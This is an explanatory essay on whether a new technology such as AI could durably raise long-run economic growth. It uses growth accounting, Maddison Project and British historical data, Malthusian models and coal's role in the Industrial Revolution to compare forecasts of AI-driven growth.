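# Could a New Technology Raise Long-Run Economic Growth as the Industrial Revolution Did?

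## Growth rates, levels and what would count as a new break

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. For most of history output per person barely grew. The Industrial Revolution, the move to machines and factories that began in Britain in the 18th century, marks the transition from near-stagnation to sustained growth, according to the scientific background to the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for the last 150 years. The economist Basil Halperin points out in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* that electricity, cars, computers and the web all show up as a continuation of that trend.

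People now disagree about whether a new technology could change the long-run growth rate again. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual candidate, and forecasts of its effect differ widely. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, the economist Tim Harford (2025) compares two of them. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years, while the research group Epoch AI suggests that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year under certain conditions. Much of that gap reflects real disagreement about machines and economies, but some of the dispute arises because people confuse a one-time gain with a lasting change in the growth rate, or use "as big as the Industrial Revolution" in different senses.

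### What the statistics measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added in producing goods and services in a country over a year. Value added is a producer's sales minus what it bought from others. A bakery that sells bread for £100 and spends £40 on flour adds £60. The miller and the farmer account for the other £40, so the flour is counted only once.

Prices rise over time and differ between countries, so statisticians correct for both. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* uses the international dollar, a hypothetical currency that buys the same quantity and quality of goods in any country and any year. Gross world product is the total GDP of all countries, corrected for inflation in the same way. The Our World in Data series combines several sources to reach back to the year 1. World Bank figures cover 1990 onwards, and earlier values are calculated from the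 growth rates in two historical databases, which are joined at 1820. The figures for the early centuries are rough estimates.

GDP per person, the usual measure of living standards, is GDP divided by population. When GDP per person grows by 2 per cent and population by 1 per cent, GDP grows by about 3 per cent. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, can rise faster than GDP per person if people use some of the gain to work fewer hours.

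Nobody observes total factor productivity directly. Economists estimate its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the part that extra labour, capital (machines, buildings, software) and land can explain. The remainder reflects better technology, but also better management and any errors in the other figures.

Most of the argument concerns the frontier economy, which already uses the best available technology and is usually represented by the United States. Poorer countries can grow much faster for a while by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. *The Great Inflection*, a written debate between Clancy, an economist of innovation, and Besiroglu, an AI researcher, discusses several East Asian economies that achieved double-digit growth this way. Their experience shows that an economy can grow at that pace, but not whether the frontier can, since it has no more advanced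 economy to copy.

### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

Growth compounds, since each year's increase starts from the previous year's larger total. The number of years an economy takes to double is roughly 70 divided by its percentage growth rate, so it doubles in about 35 years at 2 per cent a year and about 70 years at 1 per cent. (The 70 is approximately 100 times the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693.) This rule is less accurate at high rates. For 30 per cent it gives 2.3 years, while the exact answer is 2.6. The table uses exact figures.

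| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 990 years | 1.02 |
| 1% | 70 years | 1.3 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 10.8 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

On an ordinary chart, steady growth appears as a curve that gets steeper over time, so the latest decades always look dramatic even when the growth rate has not changed. A logarithmic scale avoids this because equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. An economy that doubles every 35 years rises by the same distance every 35 years, which produces a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate. A "growth break" is a lasting change in that rate, and it appears as a kink in the line. If the line keeps bending upwards, the growth rate keeps rising.

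### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose a new technology makes everyone 20 per cent richer than they would otherwise have been, and that it takes ten years to spread. It adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth over that decade, since 1.018 to the tenth power is roughly 1.2. An economy that used to grow at 2 per cent now grows at nearly 4. Once the technology has spread, growth returns to 2 per cent, but people remain 20 per cent richer than they would have been without it. This is a level effect. On the logarithmic chart, the line rises more steeply for a decade and then runs parallel to its old course, a little higher up.

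A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If a technology raises growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year and keeps it there, after ten years people are 10 per cent richer than they would have been, half the gain in the previous example. The two gains are equal in the nineteenth year. After a century, people are about 2.6 times as rich as they would have been, compared with 1.2 times for the one-time gain.

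*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its standard example of a level effect. Good, cheap lighting raised output per hour in nearly every workplace, and growth was faster while firms were installing it. Once everyone had bulbs, the direct boost to growth disappeared. The paper contrasts the bulb with the electric dynamo, which kept leading to further inventions and new factory layouts. Each of these raised growth temporarily, and when such boosts overlap, growth can stay higher for much longer. The dynamo is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. The paper's third example is the microscope, which made research itself more productive.

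Level effects can still matter. In *What's New Under the Sun*, Matt Clancy considers a single year in which American income per person grows by 2.1 per cent instead of 2. The gain is about $90 per person, and it recurs every year afterwards because later progress builds on a slightly higher base. Clancy compares this to a runner who sprints briefly, then returns to the old pace but stays ahead. Counting better health as well as the extra income, Clancy values that one year of faster growth at around $1.2 trillion.

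A level effect can also take so long to work through that a decade or two of data could easily make it look like a growth effect. For example, if a country invests more of its income, it accumulates more machines and buildings, but each addition raises output by less than the one before, and a growing share of the new investment goes to replacing what wears out. Eventually capital grows no faster than the rest of the economy. With the parameter values in the graduate textbook chapter *The Solow model*, doubling the saving rate from 10 to 20 per cent of income leaves output 17 per cent higher than it would otherwise be and long-run growth unchanged. The gap between output and its new path closes by about 5 per cent a year in that calibration, so half the adjustment takes roughly 14 years. The slower speeds that economists find in data, 1.5 to 3 per cent a year, imply 23 to 46 years.

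### The cost-share rule

How much should progress in one particular input do for the whole economy? Growth accounting, the standard method for splitting growth into its sources, offers a simple answer:

Growth of output = growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of costs × growth of capital) + (labour's share of costs × growth of hours worked)

Capital's share is about one third and labour's about two thirds. Say capital grows by 3 per cent in a year and hours by 1 per cent. Capital then contributes 1 point and labour about 0.7. If output grew by 2.7 per cent, the remaining 1 point is total factor productivity. (Higher productivity also leads firms to install more capital, so a lasting 1 per cent a year of it ends up as roughly 1.5 per cent a year in output per hour.)

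The same logic applies to any narrower input, whose contribution to growth is roughly its share of costs times its rate of improvement. If electricity makes up 5 per cent of costs and each pound spent on it goes 10 per cent further every year, the economy gains about half a percentage point of growth. An input with a tiny share can improve very quickly with no noticeable effect on the national accounts. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a remark by the economist Charles Jones that a desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Spread over some 55 years, that is an improvement of about 40 per cent a year. At an illustrative cost share of 2 per cent, it would add somewhat less than one percentage point to growth.

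The rule is reliable for small changes but only a first guess for large ones, because large changes also alter the input's share. When an input becomes very cheap and people have little extra use for it, they spend less on it, and further improvements add less to the economy. If that 5 per cent input became completely free and nobody wanted any more of it, the economy would make a one-time gain of about 5 per cent. When the cheap input can take over work that costlier inputs used to do, its share and its contribution can grow instead. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which of these will happen.

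### Turning levels into rates

Forecasters often state a total gain by some date, while others quote a yearly rate. The yearly rate is the nth root of the final level divided by the starting level, minus one, where n is the number of years. An economy that becomes twice as rich in 15 years has grown by 4.7 per cent a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich has grown by 16.6 per cent a year. These figures include ordinary growth, which at 2 per cent a year would by itself make people about 35 per cent richer over the same period.

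Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe the dispute as one between Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American GDP over ten years, and people who think gross world product could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. The first figure is a total increase in the level of GDP, while the second is an annual growth rate. Acemoglu's figure amounts to less than 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year on average. Growth of 30 per cent a year for a decade would bring the world economy to nearly 14 times its initial size.

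*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, gives both levels and growth rates. In its "substantial" scenario, GDP rises by 8 per cent by 2030. Ordinary growth would deliver about that much in four years, so the 8 per cent is presumably a gain over the path without the extra AI. That gain averages about 1.9 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2030. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle quotes growth of 5.4 per cent a year for the same scenario, which is consistent with the 8 per cent if most of the gain arrives late. The "modest" and "extreme" scenarios have growth of 2.4 and 15.4 per cent a year.

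### Three meanings of "comparable to the Industrial Revolution"

According to Matt Clancy's *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026), British growth per person rose from about 0.07 per cent a year in the late Middle Ages to 1.02 per cent by 1850. That is a rise of slightly less than one percentage point, or about fifteenfold. In an economy that starts at 2 per cent, the same rise in percentage points would bring growth to about 3 per cent a year, while a fifteenfold rise would bring it to about 30 per cent.

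A repeat of the Industrial Revolution would be a lasting rise in growth of one or two percentage points, to perhaps 3 or 4 per cent a year. Gregory Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes the original break as a rise in efficiency growth from close to zero to close to 1 per cent a year in successful economies. No technology since has durably raised growth by a point in the most advanced economies. The columnist Mike Dolan, in *Can AI break a 150-year trend without overheating the economy?*, cites strategists at the asset manager BlackRock who think it would be difficult, though not impossible, for AI to lift the United States above its 2 per cent trend. A temporary rise would not count as a new break. By Coyle's account, the spread of broadband added about a point to American growth in the late 1990s, but the long-run trend did not change.

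Measured as a multiple, a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would make growth about ten times faster than it is now. Income per person grows at 2 per cent a year, so it would have to grow at 20 per cent. The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30 per cent a year, but that refers to gross world product. Tom Davidson (2021) used this threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* to ask whether such growth might occur by 2100. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) required gross world product in a year to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output by 40 per cent and it then rebounded by 60 per cent, output would still be 4 per cent lower than before the disaster.

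Clancy and Besiroglu require growth of at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for a decade. Clancy notes that ten years at 20 per cent growth would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the normal pace. Some people in the AI industry expect growth in this range or beyond it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) collect predictions of 10 to 15 per cent, 30 per cent and even 100 per cent a year. Their own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5 per cent, which they call "already massive". If it lasted, it would meet the threshold of a percentage point or two. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, objects that the higher rates would require enormous increases in the consumption of food, energy and housing.

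The last meaning compares the change with the normal variation in growth from year to year. This variation is measured in standard deviations, which show how far individual years typically stray from the average. A rise of one percentage point stands out more where growth is steady than where it routinely swings by several points. Clancy calculates that, on this scale, a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would take frontier growth to about 2.8 per cent a year. That is very close to the result of adding one percentage point, and far below 20 or 30 per cent.

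Explosive growth can also occur without a growth break. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires only a single year of explosive growth, and one of their arguments concerns a burst of automation whose effect on growth might be temporary. If the world economy grew by 30 per cent a year for three years and then returned to its old growth rate, it would have had explosive growth, but the lasting result would be only a level effect, with output more than doubled.

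## Output, productivity and life expectancy since the 18th century

How much the Industrial Revolution raised growth depends on how slowly economies grew before it, which nobody measured at the time. Economic historians have since estimated it from harvests, wages, tax rolls and parish registers. Their figures are fairly reliable for Britain in 1850, less so for England in 1400, and little better than informed guesses for most of the world before 1820.

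### World income since 1820

Most comparisons of income over the centuries use GDP estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which cover countries on every continent. A group of researchers called the Maddison Project now keeps the series up to date. Bolt and van Zanden, who produce the updates, describe the method in a chapter for the OECD. They start with a survey of prices in 1990 to express each country's income in a common currency, then apply that country's own growth rates backwards to the earliest estimate and forwards to the present.

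An error in the starting prices shifts the estimates for a country's whole history. When Bolt and van Zanden replaced the 1990 prices with prices from 2011, a year of expensive oil, Iraq came out as the richest country in the world in 1820. The 1990 prices also agreed better with separate historical comparisons between pairs of countries, so Bolt and van Zanden kept those prices for the earlier period.

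The growth rates vary widely in quality. The project itself warns in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900. For pre-industrial economies, researchers mostly infer income from wages and the share of people living in towns. Maddison's original data had 158 observations from before 1820, and the 2023 edition has nearly 2,800, but Bolt and van Zanden still give five of the world's eight regions their lowest quality grade for 1820. Their figure for sub-Saharan Africa is exactly $800 per person in 1820, 1850 and 1870, which must be an assumption.

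The table gives their estimates of GDP per person, in US dollars at 2011 prices.

| | 1820 | 1870 | 1900 | 1950 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,306 | 5,829 | 7,594 | 11,061 | 37,334 |
| United States | 2,674 | 4,803 | 8,038 | 15,240 | 53,015 |
| Western Europe | 2,307 | 3,301 | 4,724 | 7,263 | 38,511 |
| East Asia | 1,089 | 989 | 1,086 | 1,122 | 15,698 |
| South and South-East Asia | 929 | 850 | 994 | 1,070 | 6,991 |
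| World | 1,174 | 1,498 | 2,212 | 3,351 | 14,700 |

World income per person rose 12.5-fold between 1820 and 2016. Population grew from roughly 1 billion to 7.5 billion, so gross world product rose about ninetyfold, or 2.3 per cent a year. Income per person grew by 0.5 per cent a year between 1820 and 1870, 1.3 per cent a year between 1870 and 1900, and a record 2.9 per cent a year between 1950 and 1970, when Western Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States.

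These averages are misleading about when most people's incomes began to rise. East Asia was barely richer in 1950 than in 1820. Bolt and van Zanden also calculate growth with each country weighted by its population, which better reflects a typical person's experience. On that measure, growth was 0.02 per cent a year from 1820 to 1850 and 0.74 per cent from 1870 to 1900. It was fastest in the decade from 2000 to 2010, at 4.2 per cent, long after growth in the richest countries had peaked.

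### Britain before and during the Industrial Revolution

Britain has the best early data, largely because of a project to reconstruct its national income year by year from 1270. In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) add up the output of farms, industries and services. They take crop yields and livestock numbers from the accounts of medieval manors, then from probate inventories, which list a dead person's possessions, and for the latest period from farm accounts. They estimate much of industrial output from tin, iron, coal, cloth and leather, and printing from the number of new English book titles. The estimates for services are the weakest, since for the years before 1700 they assume that housing and domestic service grew in line with population.

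As a check, they test whether their estimated farm output could have fed their estimated population. They reckon that the main crops and livestock had to supply about 1,500 kilocalories per person a day. They get 1,334 for the 1310s, the decade of the Great Famine, and 2,042 for the 1380s, after the Black Death had roughly halved the population. This gives some reason to trust the totals.

Their growth rates for Great Britain, in per cent a year, are as follows.

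| | GDP | Population | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| 1830–1870 | 2.40 | 1.18 | 1.22 |

Total output grew faster from about 1780, but most of the increase went to supporting a larger population. Income per person did not grow by 1 per cent a year until after 1830, when the steam engine was more than a century old.

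These growth rates were high only by comparison with what came before, and would be unremarkable today. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, puts British growth in its strongest years at 2.3 per cent a year, against 2.2 per cent for the United States between 2000 and 2025. The American population grew by about 0.8 per cent a year over that period, so income per person rose by about 1.4 per cent a year, slightly faster than in Britain between 1830 and 1870.

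Estimates of earlier growth differ by a factor of about three. Broadberry and colleagues find that English income per person grew by 0.20 per cent a year between 1270 and 1700, enough to more than double it. Broadberry's later summary in *British Economic Growth and Development* gives 0.13 per cent for 1086 to 1700. Clancy uses a figure of 0.07 per cent for 1252 to 1652, which leaves out the late 17th century, one of the periods of faster growth. Other historians, working from wages and rents, find no lasting growth before the 19th century.

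The rise in growth during the Industrial Revolution is more reliably stated in percentage points than as a multiple, because the multiple divides by a small and badly measured number. Clancy's fifteenfold rise becomes sixfold if growth went from 0.20 to 1.22 per cent instead, but both are increases of roughly one percentage point.

Early growth was also uneven, which averages hide. In England it came mostly when the population was falling, above all after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the same land. In Broadberry's account, Britain later stood out because its economy seldom shrank, so it kept the gains of its good years.

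### When ordinary lives changed

*The Hinge of Human History* (2023) argues that the real turning point was 1870. It cites the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill, who as late as 1871 let stand a judgement that mechanical inventions had not yet begun to produce their great changes in human destiny. Halperin instead describes growth rising in steps, from 0.01 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent around 1750, 1 per cent around 1870 and eventually 2 per cent. The British table fits Mill's view fairly well, since a person aged 60 in 1830 had lived through decades of famous inventions while average income grew by less than 0.5 per cent a year.

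Broader measures of welfare improved more slowly than income. A composite index for England published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2022) shows no gain by 1800, and its gain between 1760 and 1850 was about a fifth smaller than GDP per person suggests. According to the Economic History Society's *British wellbeing 1780-1850*, health and income alternately raised British wellbeing after 1780, until worsening health halted the improvement in the 1840s.

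### The American trend and the productivity peak

By Bolt and van Zanden's estimate, the United States caught up with Britain in income per person around 1880 and has been the frontier economy ever since. In their figures, its income per person grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1870 and 2016, somewhat less than the usual figure of 2 per cent. Over 146 years, growth of 1.7 per cent makes people about 11 times as rich, and growth of 2 per cent about 18 times.

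Part of the gap comes from a choice about how to adjust the data. A separate study found that Americans were 26 per cent richer than the British in 1907–09, which did not fit the older series. To accommodate this result, Bolt and van Zanden changed their estimates of American growth between 1908 and 1950. In the 2023 edition they changed the British series for those years instead. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), which uses American sources, puts growth in income per person at 1.8 per cent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.4 per cent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.8 per cent from 1970 to 2014, an average of almost exactly 2 per cent.

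The trend is steady over generations, but growth can depart from it for a decade or two. In Bolt and van Zanden's data, American income per person grew by 2.3 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s but by only 0.9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2016, a period that includes the financial crisis. The largest departure was the Great Depression of the 1930s, after which income returned to roughly its earlier trend. A slow or fast decade is therefore weak evidence that the trend has changed.

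Output per hour has grown less steadily than income. Official American figures begin in 1947, and economists reconstruct earlier ones from censuses of population and industry. Gordon finds that output per hour grew by 1.8 per cent a year between 1870 and 1920, 2.8 per cent between 1920 and 1970, and 1.6 per cent between 1970 and 2014. Total factor productivity varied more, growing almost three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as in either of the other periods.

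Income per person in the United States has grown more steadily than productivity, because changes in working time happened to offset some of the changes in productivity growth. Between 1920 and 1970 the working week got shorter and people spent more years in school and retirement, so Americans took part of their productivity gains as free time. After 1970, as more women took paid jobs, hours per person rose slightly, which offset some of the slowdown in productivity growth.

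Those fifty years are also the closest thing to a second growth break in the frontier economy. Growth in output per hour rose by a percentage point and stayed high for decades. It fell back in the early 1970s and has stayed lower since, except for about a decade around 2000. An economist looking at the figures in 1965 could reasonably have thought the higher rate was permanent.

### Life expectancy

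Life expectancy at birth is the average lifespan of a hypothetical group of babies who face the current year's death rates at each age. Deaths in early childhood lower it substantially. If a third of babies die at age one and the rest live to 45 on average, life expectancy at birth is about 30.

The world average before industrialization was near that figure. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser followed the general view of historians in putting it at 25 to 30 years, and estimated that it had risen by about 36 years by 2000. The United Nations now puts the world average at about 73 years. Every country today has a higher life expectancy than any country had in 1800.

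Demographers can trace the highest national life expectancy more precisely, because Sweden and a few other countries have long registered deaths. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel identified the country where women had the highest life expectancy in each year. The record rose from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000, a very steady gain of nearly two and a half years per decade. It repeatedly passed limits that experts had declared final.

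Record life expectancy rose by a constant number of years per decade, whereas American income grew by a constant percentage. The percentage growth of record life expectancy therefore slowed, from about 0.5 per cent a year in 1840 to 0.3 per cent in 2000. A single straight line may also be too simple. The demographers Jacques Vallin and France Meslé re-examined the data in 2009 and preferred several segments, with the fastest gains between the 1880s and about 1960.

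Life expectancy has risen more slowly since 2000. At the old rate, the record for women would now be above 90, but Japanese women had a life expectancy of 87.1 years in 2024, up from 84.6 in 2000. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that gains have slowed across the longest-lived populations since 1990. This is largely because very few children now die in rich countries. Saving a child from diphtheria adds perhaps 70 years of life, while saving an 85-year-old from a heart attack adds only a few. Further large gains would have to come from keeping old people alive much longer.

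Life expectancy did not always rise with income. British income per person rose by nearly two-thirds between 1830 and 1870, yet life expectancy in England stayed close to 40, partly because so many people had moved into crowded, filthy towns. Its lasting rise began only in about 1870, as cities built sewers and piped in clean water. Over the next two decades, Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch established that germs cause infectious disease, which gave doctors and officials a much better idea of what to prevent. Vaccination against smallpox dates from 1796, but most other vaccines came after Pasteur and Koch's work.

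Poorer countries could later adopt these methods without first becoming rich. In Bolt and van Zanden's data, China's income per person was about $1,900 in 1980, compared with $3,300 in Britain in 1820. Yet life expectancy in China was about 64, compared with roughly 40 in Britain in 1820. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising income accounted for only 10 to 25 per cent of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Income still helped indirectly, because the discoveries came from rich countries that could pay for laboratories. But a country's own GDP did not reliably predict when its people began to live longer.

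### Muehlhauser's six measures

To compare the Industrial Revolution with the rest of recorded history, Muehlhauser charted six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000: life expectancy, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. Muehlhauser used war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to bomb the other side of the world within hours can also send goods there, and that wars leave unusually good records.

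All six measures turn sharply upwards at some point between about 1800 and 1870, and the turn is visible even on a logarithmic scale. No other change in the three thousand years is comparable. Muehlhauser estimated that the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed nearly 10 per cent of the world's population, but neither they nor the other major catastrophes he examined had a lasting effect on the trends.

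The flat part of the chart, however, is based on very little measured data. For life expectancy and poverty, Muehlhauser drew a gently sloping line through the centuries before 1800. The database on democracy begins in 1800, so every earlier year has a value of zero. The figures for energy and weapons come from a single historian, Ian Morris, and cover only the leading regions of the West and East. The six measures are therefore not six independent pieces of evidence that nothing changed.

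Muehlhauser's chart takes world GDP per person from DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* (1998), which estimates incomes before 1820 in two ways. One assumes that incomes in Asia and Africa did not change between 1500 and 1820, and the other infers income from population growth. DeLong also reduces early incomes by a factor of about four, because people then could not buy most modern goods at any price. As a result, the chart shows world income per person rising more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000, while Bolt and van Zanden's figures show a rise of about eightfold from 1820. The adjustment is defensible, but it makes the upturn in income look much steeper.

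Scholars also disagree about how poor most people were before 1800. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel argue from wages, heights and death rates that the spread of capitalism after 1500 dramatically worsened human welfare. Koyama (2026), in *More on Degrowth*, dismisses their article as a polemic and stands by the common estimate that about 90 per cent of humanity lived in extreme poverty before 1800. The evidence on health leaves room for argument because most data on the quality of life go back no further than about 1700, as the blog Cold Takes points out. The little that exists for earlier periods shows no clear improvement in health or nutrition.

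The conclusion that average growth was very slow before 1800 does not depend on any of these assumptions, though. People cannot live for long on less than a subsistence income, which Bolt and van Zanden put at about $694 a year in 2011 prices. Their world average for 1820 is $1,174, only 1.7 times as much. Even if everyone alive in the year 1 had lived at subsistence, income per person would have grown by just 0.03 per cent a year over the next 18 centuries. If the true figure for 1820 was twice their estimate, the rate would still be below 0.07 per cent. Incomes may have risen and fallen sharply within that period, and some regions did better than the average. Around the North Sea, GDP per person tripled between 1347 and 1820, but that is still growth of less than a quarter of a per cent a year.

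## How the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate

Growth was slow before 1800, even though Europeans took up heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), such discoveries had no noticeable effect on long-run growth. One explanation, given by the English economist Thomas Malthus in 1798, was that when people had more to eat, more of them survived, and the larger population eventually used up the gain.

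### The Malthusian economy

Imagine a country where most people farm and nobody can add to the land. If the population doubles, each worker has half as much land. Farmers move on to poorer soil or work the old fields harder, so output rises but does not double, and output per person falls. Better methods push the other way. The net result is roughly:

Growth of income per person = productivity growth − (land's share of production × population growth)

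Land's share measures how strongly output depends on land. With a share of 0.5, adding 10 per cent more land and nothing else would raise output by about 5 per cent. The equation leaves out capital, but if machines and buildings grow in line with output, both terms get larger in the same proportion.

Suppose productivity grows by 0.5 per cent a year, population grows by 1 per cent and land's share is 0.5. Income per person then grows by 0.5 − (0.5 × 1), which is zero. The whole economy still grows by 1 per cent a year, the same rate as the population.

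That exact balance follows from Malthus's other assumption, that births rise and deaths fall as people get richer. Suppose the population is constant when farmers begin to improve their methods by 0.5 per cent a year. At first, income per person also rises by 0.5 per cent a year. Couples then marry earlier and fewer children die, so the population starts to grow and income rises more slowly. Once population growth reaches 1 per cent, income stops rising. It stays at its new level only as long as the improvements continue. In a Malthusian economy, then, even a lasting rise in productivity growth raises the level of income per person but not its long-run growth rate.

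The table shows what happens if land's share falls while productivity still grows by 0.5 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent.

| Land's share | Loss from population growth (points a year) | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

Income grows faster in each row, although the pace of invention never changes. Faster population growth could cancel the gain again, but with a land share of 0.1 it would have to reach 5 per cent a year to keep income constant, and no large population has sustained that rate through births alone.

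### When productivity began to grow in England

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used this relationship to date the start of productivity growth in England. Their main data are the population and the real daily wages of unskilled building workers for each decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. If productivity does not change, wages should fall when the population rises and rise when it falls, along the same curve. Productivity growth shifts the curve, so the same number of people can earn more.

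From 1300 to 1630, English wages and population stayed close to a single curve, with wages falling as population rose. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose steeply. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. After that, wages and population began to rise together, which cannot happen without productivity growth.

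Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the slope of the curve using the Black Death of 1348, which reduced the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. From the slope, they estimate that land had a weight of 0.54 in production.

"When Did Growth Begin?" finds that productivity in England did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2 per cent a decade (about 0.2 per cent a year) between 1600 and 1800, and by 5 per cent a decade (about 0.5 per cent a year) between 1810 and 1860. The starting date is uncertain. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60 per cent, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73 per cent. Still, 1600 is the most likely date in every version tested, more than a century before the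 first practical steam engine.

For the years after 1760, Bouscasse and colleagues let land's weight in production change and used rents to estimate it. Labour and capital were growing very fast while the amount of land stayed the same, so rents should have soared if production had still depended on land as much as before. Rents rose only modestly, so the researchers infer that land's weight had fallen to 0.29 by 1860. When they hold the weight at its old value, they estimate productivity growth in the early 19th century at 16 per cent a decade instead of 5. They conclude that much of the faster growth in output came from the falling importance of land.

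The simple formula gives a smaller direct effect than that comparison suggests. England's population grew by about 1 per cent a year between 1740 and 1860. At that rate, a fall in land's weight from 0.54 to 0.29 adds a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth in income per person, whereas the gap between 16 and 5 per cent a decade is about one point a year. Part of that gap reflects how output was divided, because the model starts from wages. Labour's weight in the model rises from 0.23 to 0.36, which by itself would raise wages by more than half relative to output per worker. Other estimates of national income also show landlords' share shrinking, but they show profits gaining most of what landlords lost, and labour's share changing little. The evidence that land became less important is therefore much stronger than the evidence on exactly how much this added to growth.

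Wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although productivity was growing. Using the same model, Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down about as fast as productivity pushed them up. Friedrich Engels instead blamed capitalists for keeping the gains.

### Coal as a substitute for land

Before industrialization, people depended on land for fuel as well as food. *The organic economy* (Warde, 2024) estimates that firewood supplied about half of Europe's energy, and that most of the rest came from food for people and fodder for working animals. All of it grew on land, and plants turn only about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them into plant matter. Coal also comes from plants, but from forests that accumulated over millions of years, so miners could draw on a huge stock of energy without waiting for new trees to grow.

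The historian Tony Wrigley, writing for VoxEU, describes two steps in the switch to coal. At first people used it only for heat. They could burn it under a salt pan or a dye vat, but iron was harder because impurities from the coal spoiled the metal. In 1709 the ironmaster Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a purified form of coal. Movement still depended mostly on muscle, which needed food and fodder. The steam engine removed that limit by turning heat into motion. Thomas Newcomen built the first successful one in 1712 to pump water out of mines.

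Wrigley's figures for England and Wales show how far coal outgrew everything else. They are in petajoules a year. (One petajoule would feed about 250,000 adults for a year.)

| | 1561–70 | 1700–09 | 1750–59 | 1800–09 | 1850–59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals | 36 | 60 | 63 | 76 | 118 |
| Firewood | 21 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
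| Total | 65 | 169 | 231 | 517 | 1,835 |

Woodland could not have supplied this much energy. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal that England mined in 1800 would have taken 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the country. At the same ratio, replacing the coal burned in the 1850s would have taken about 45 million acres, more than the 32 million in all of England. The Economics Observatory cites an estimate that if woodland for charcoal had covered half of Britain, ironmasters could have made at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. By 1850 they were making 2.5 million.

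Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, tested whether coal affected where Europe grew. They had no regional income figures that went back far enough, so they used the populations of European cities between 1300 and 1900. Cities near coalfields grew no faster than others before 1750, but substantially faster afterwards. Because people might have looked harder for coal near cities that were already thriving, the researchers also measured each city's distance from rocks of the Carboniferous period, where coal is common, and found the same result. In a 2014 version of the paper, they attributed about 60 per cent of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900 to the new uses of coal.

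City size is an imperfect measure of income, however. Some of the people who moved to the coalfields would otherwise have worked in another town, so coal could have had a large effect on where industry located but a smaller effect on total output. The economic historians Gregory Clark and David Jacks argued in 2007 that the effect on total output was small. They imagined a Europe without coal, in which Britain imported timber from the Baltic instead, and estimated that the extra fuel cost would have been at most 4 per cent of GDP even in the 1860s.

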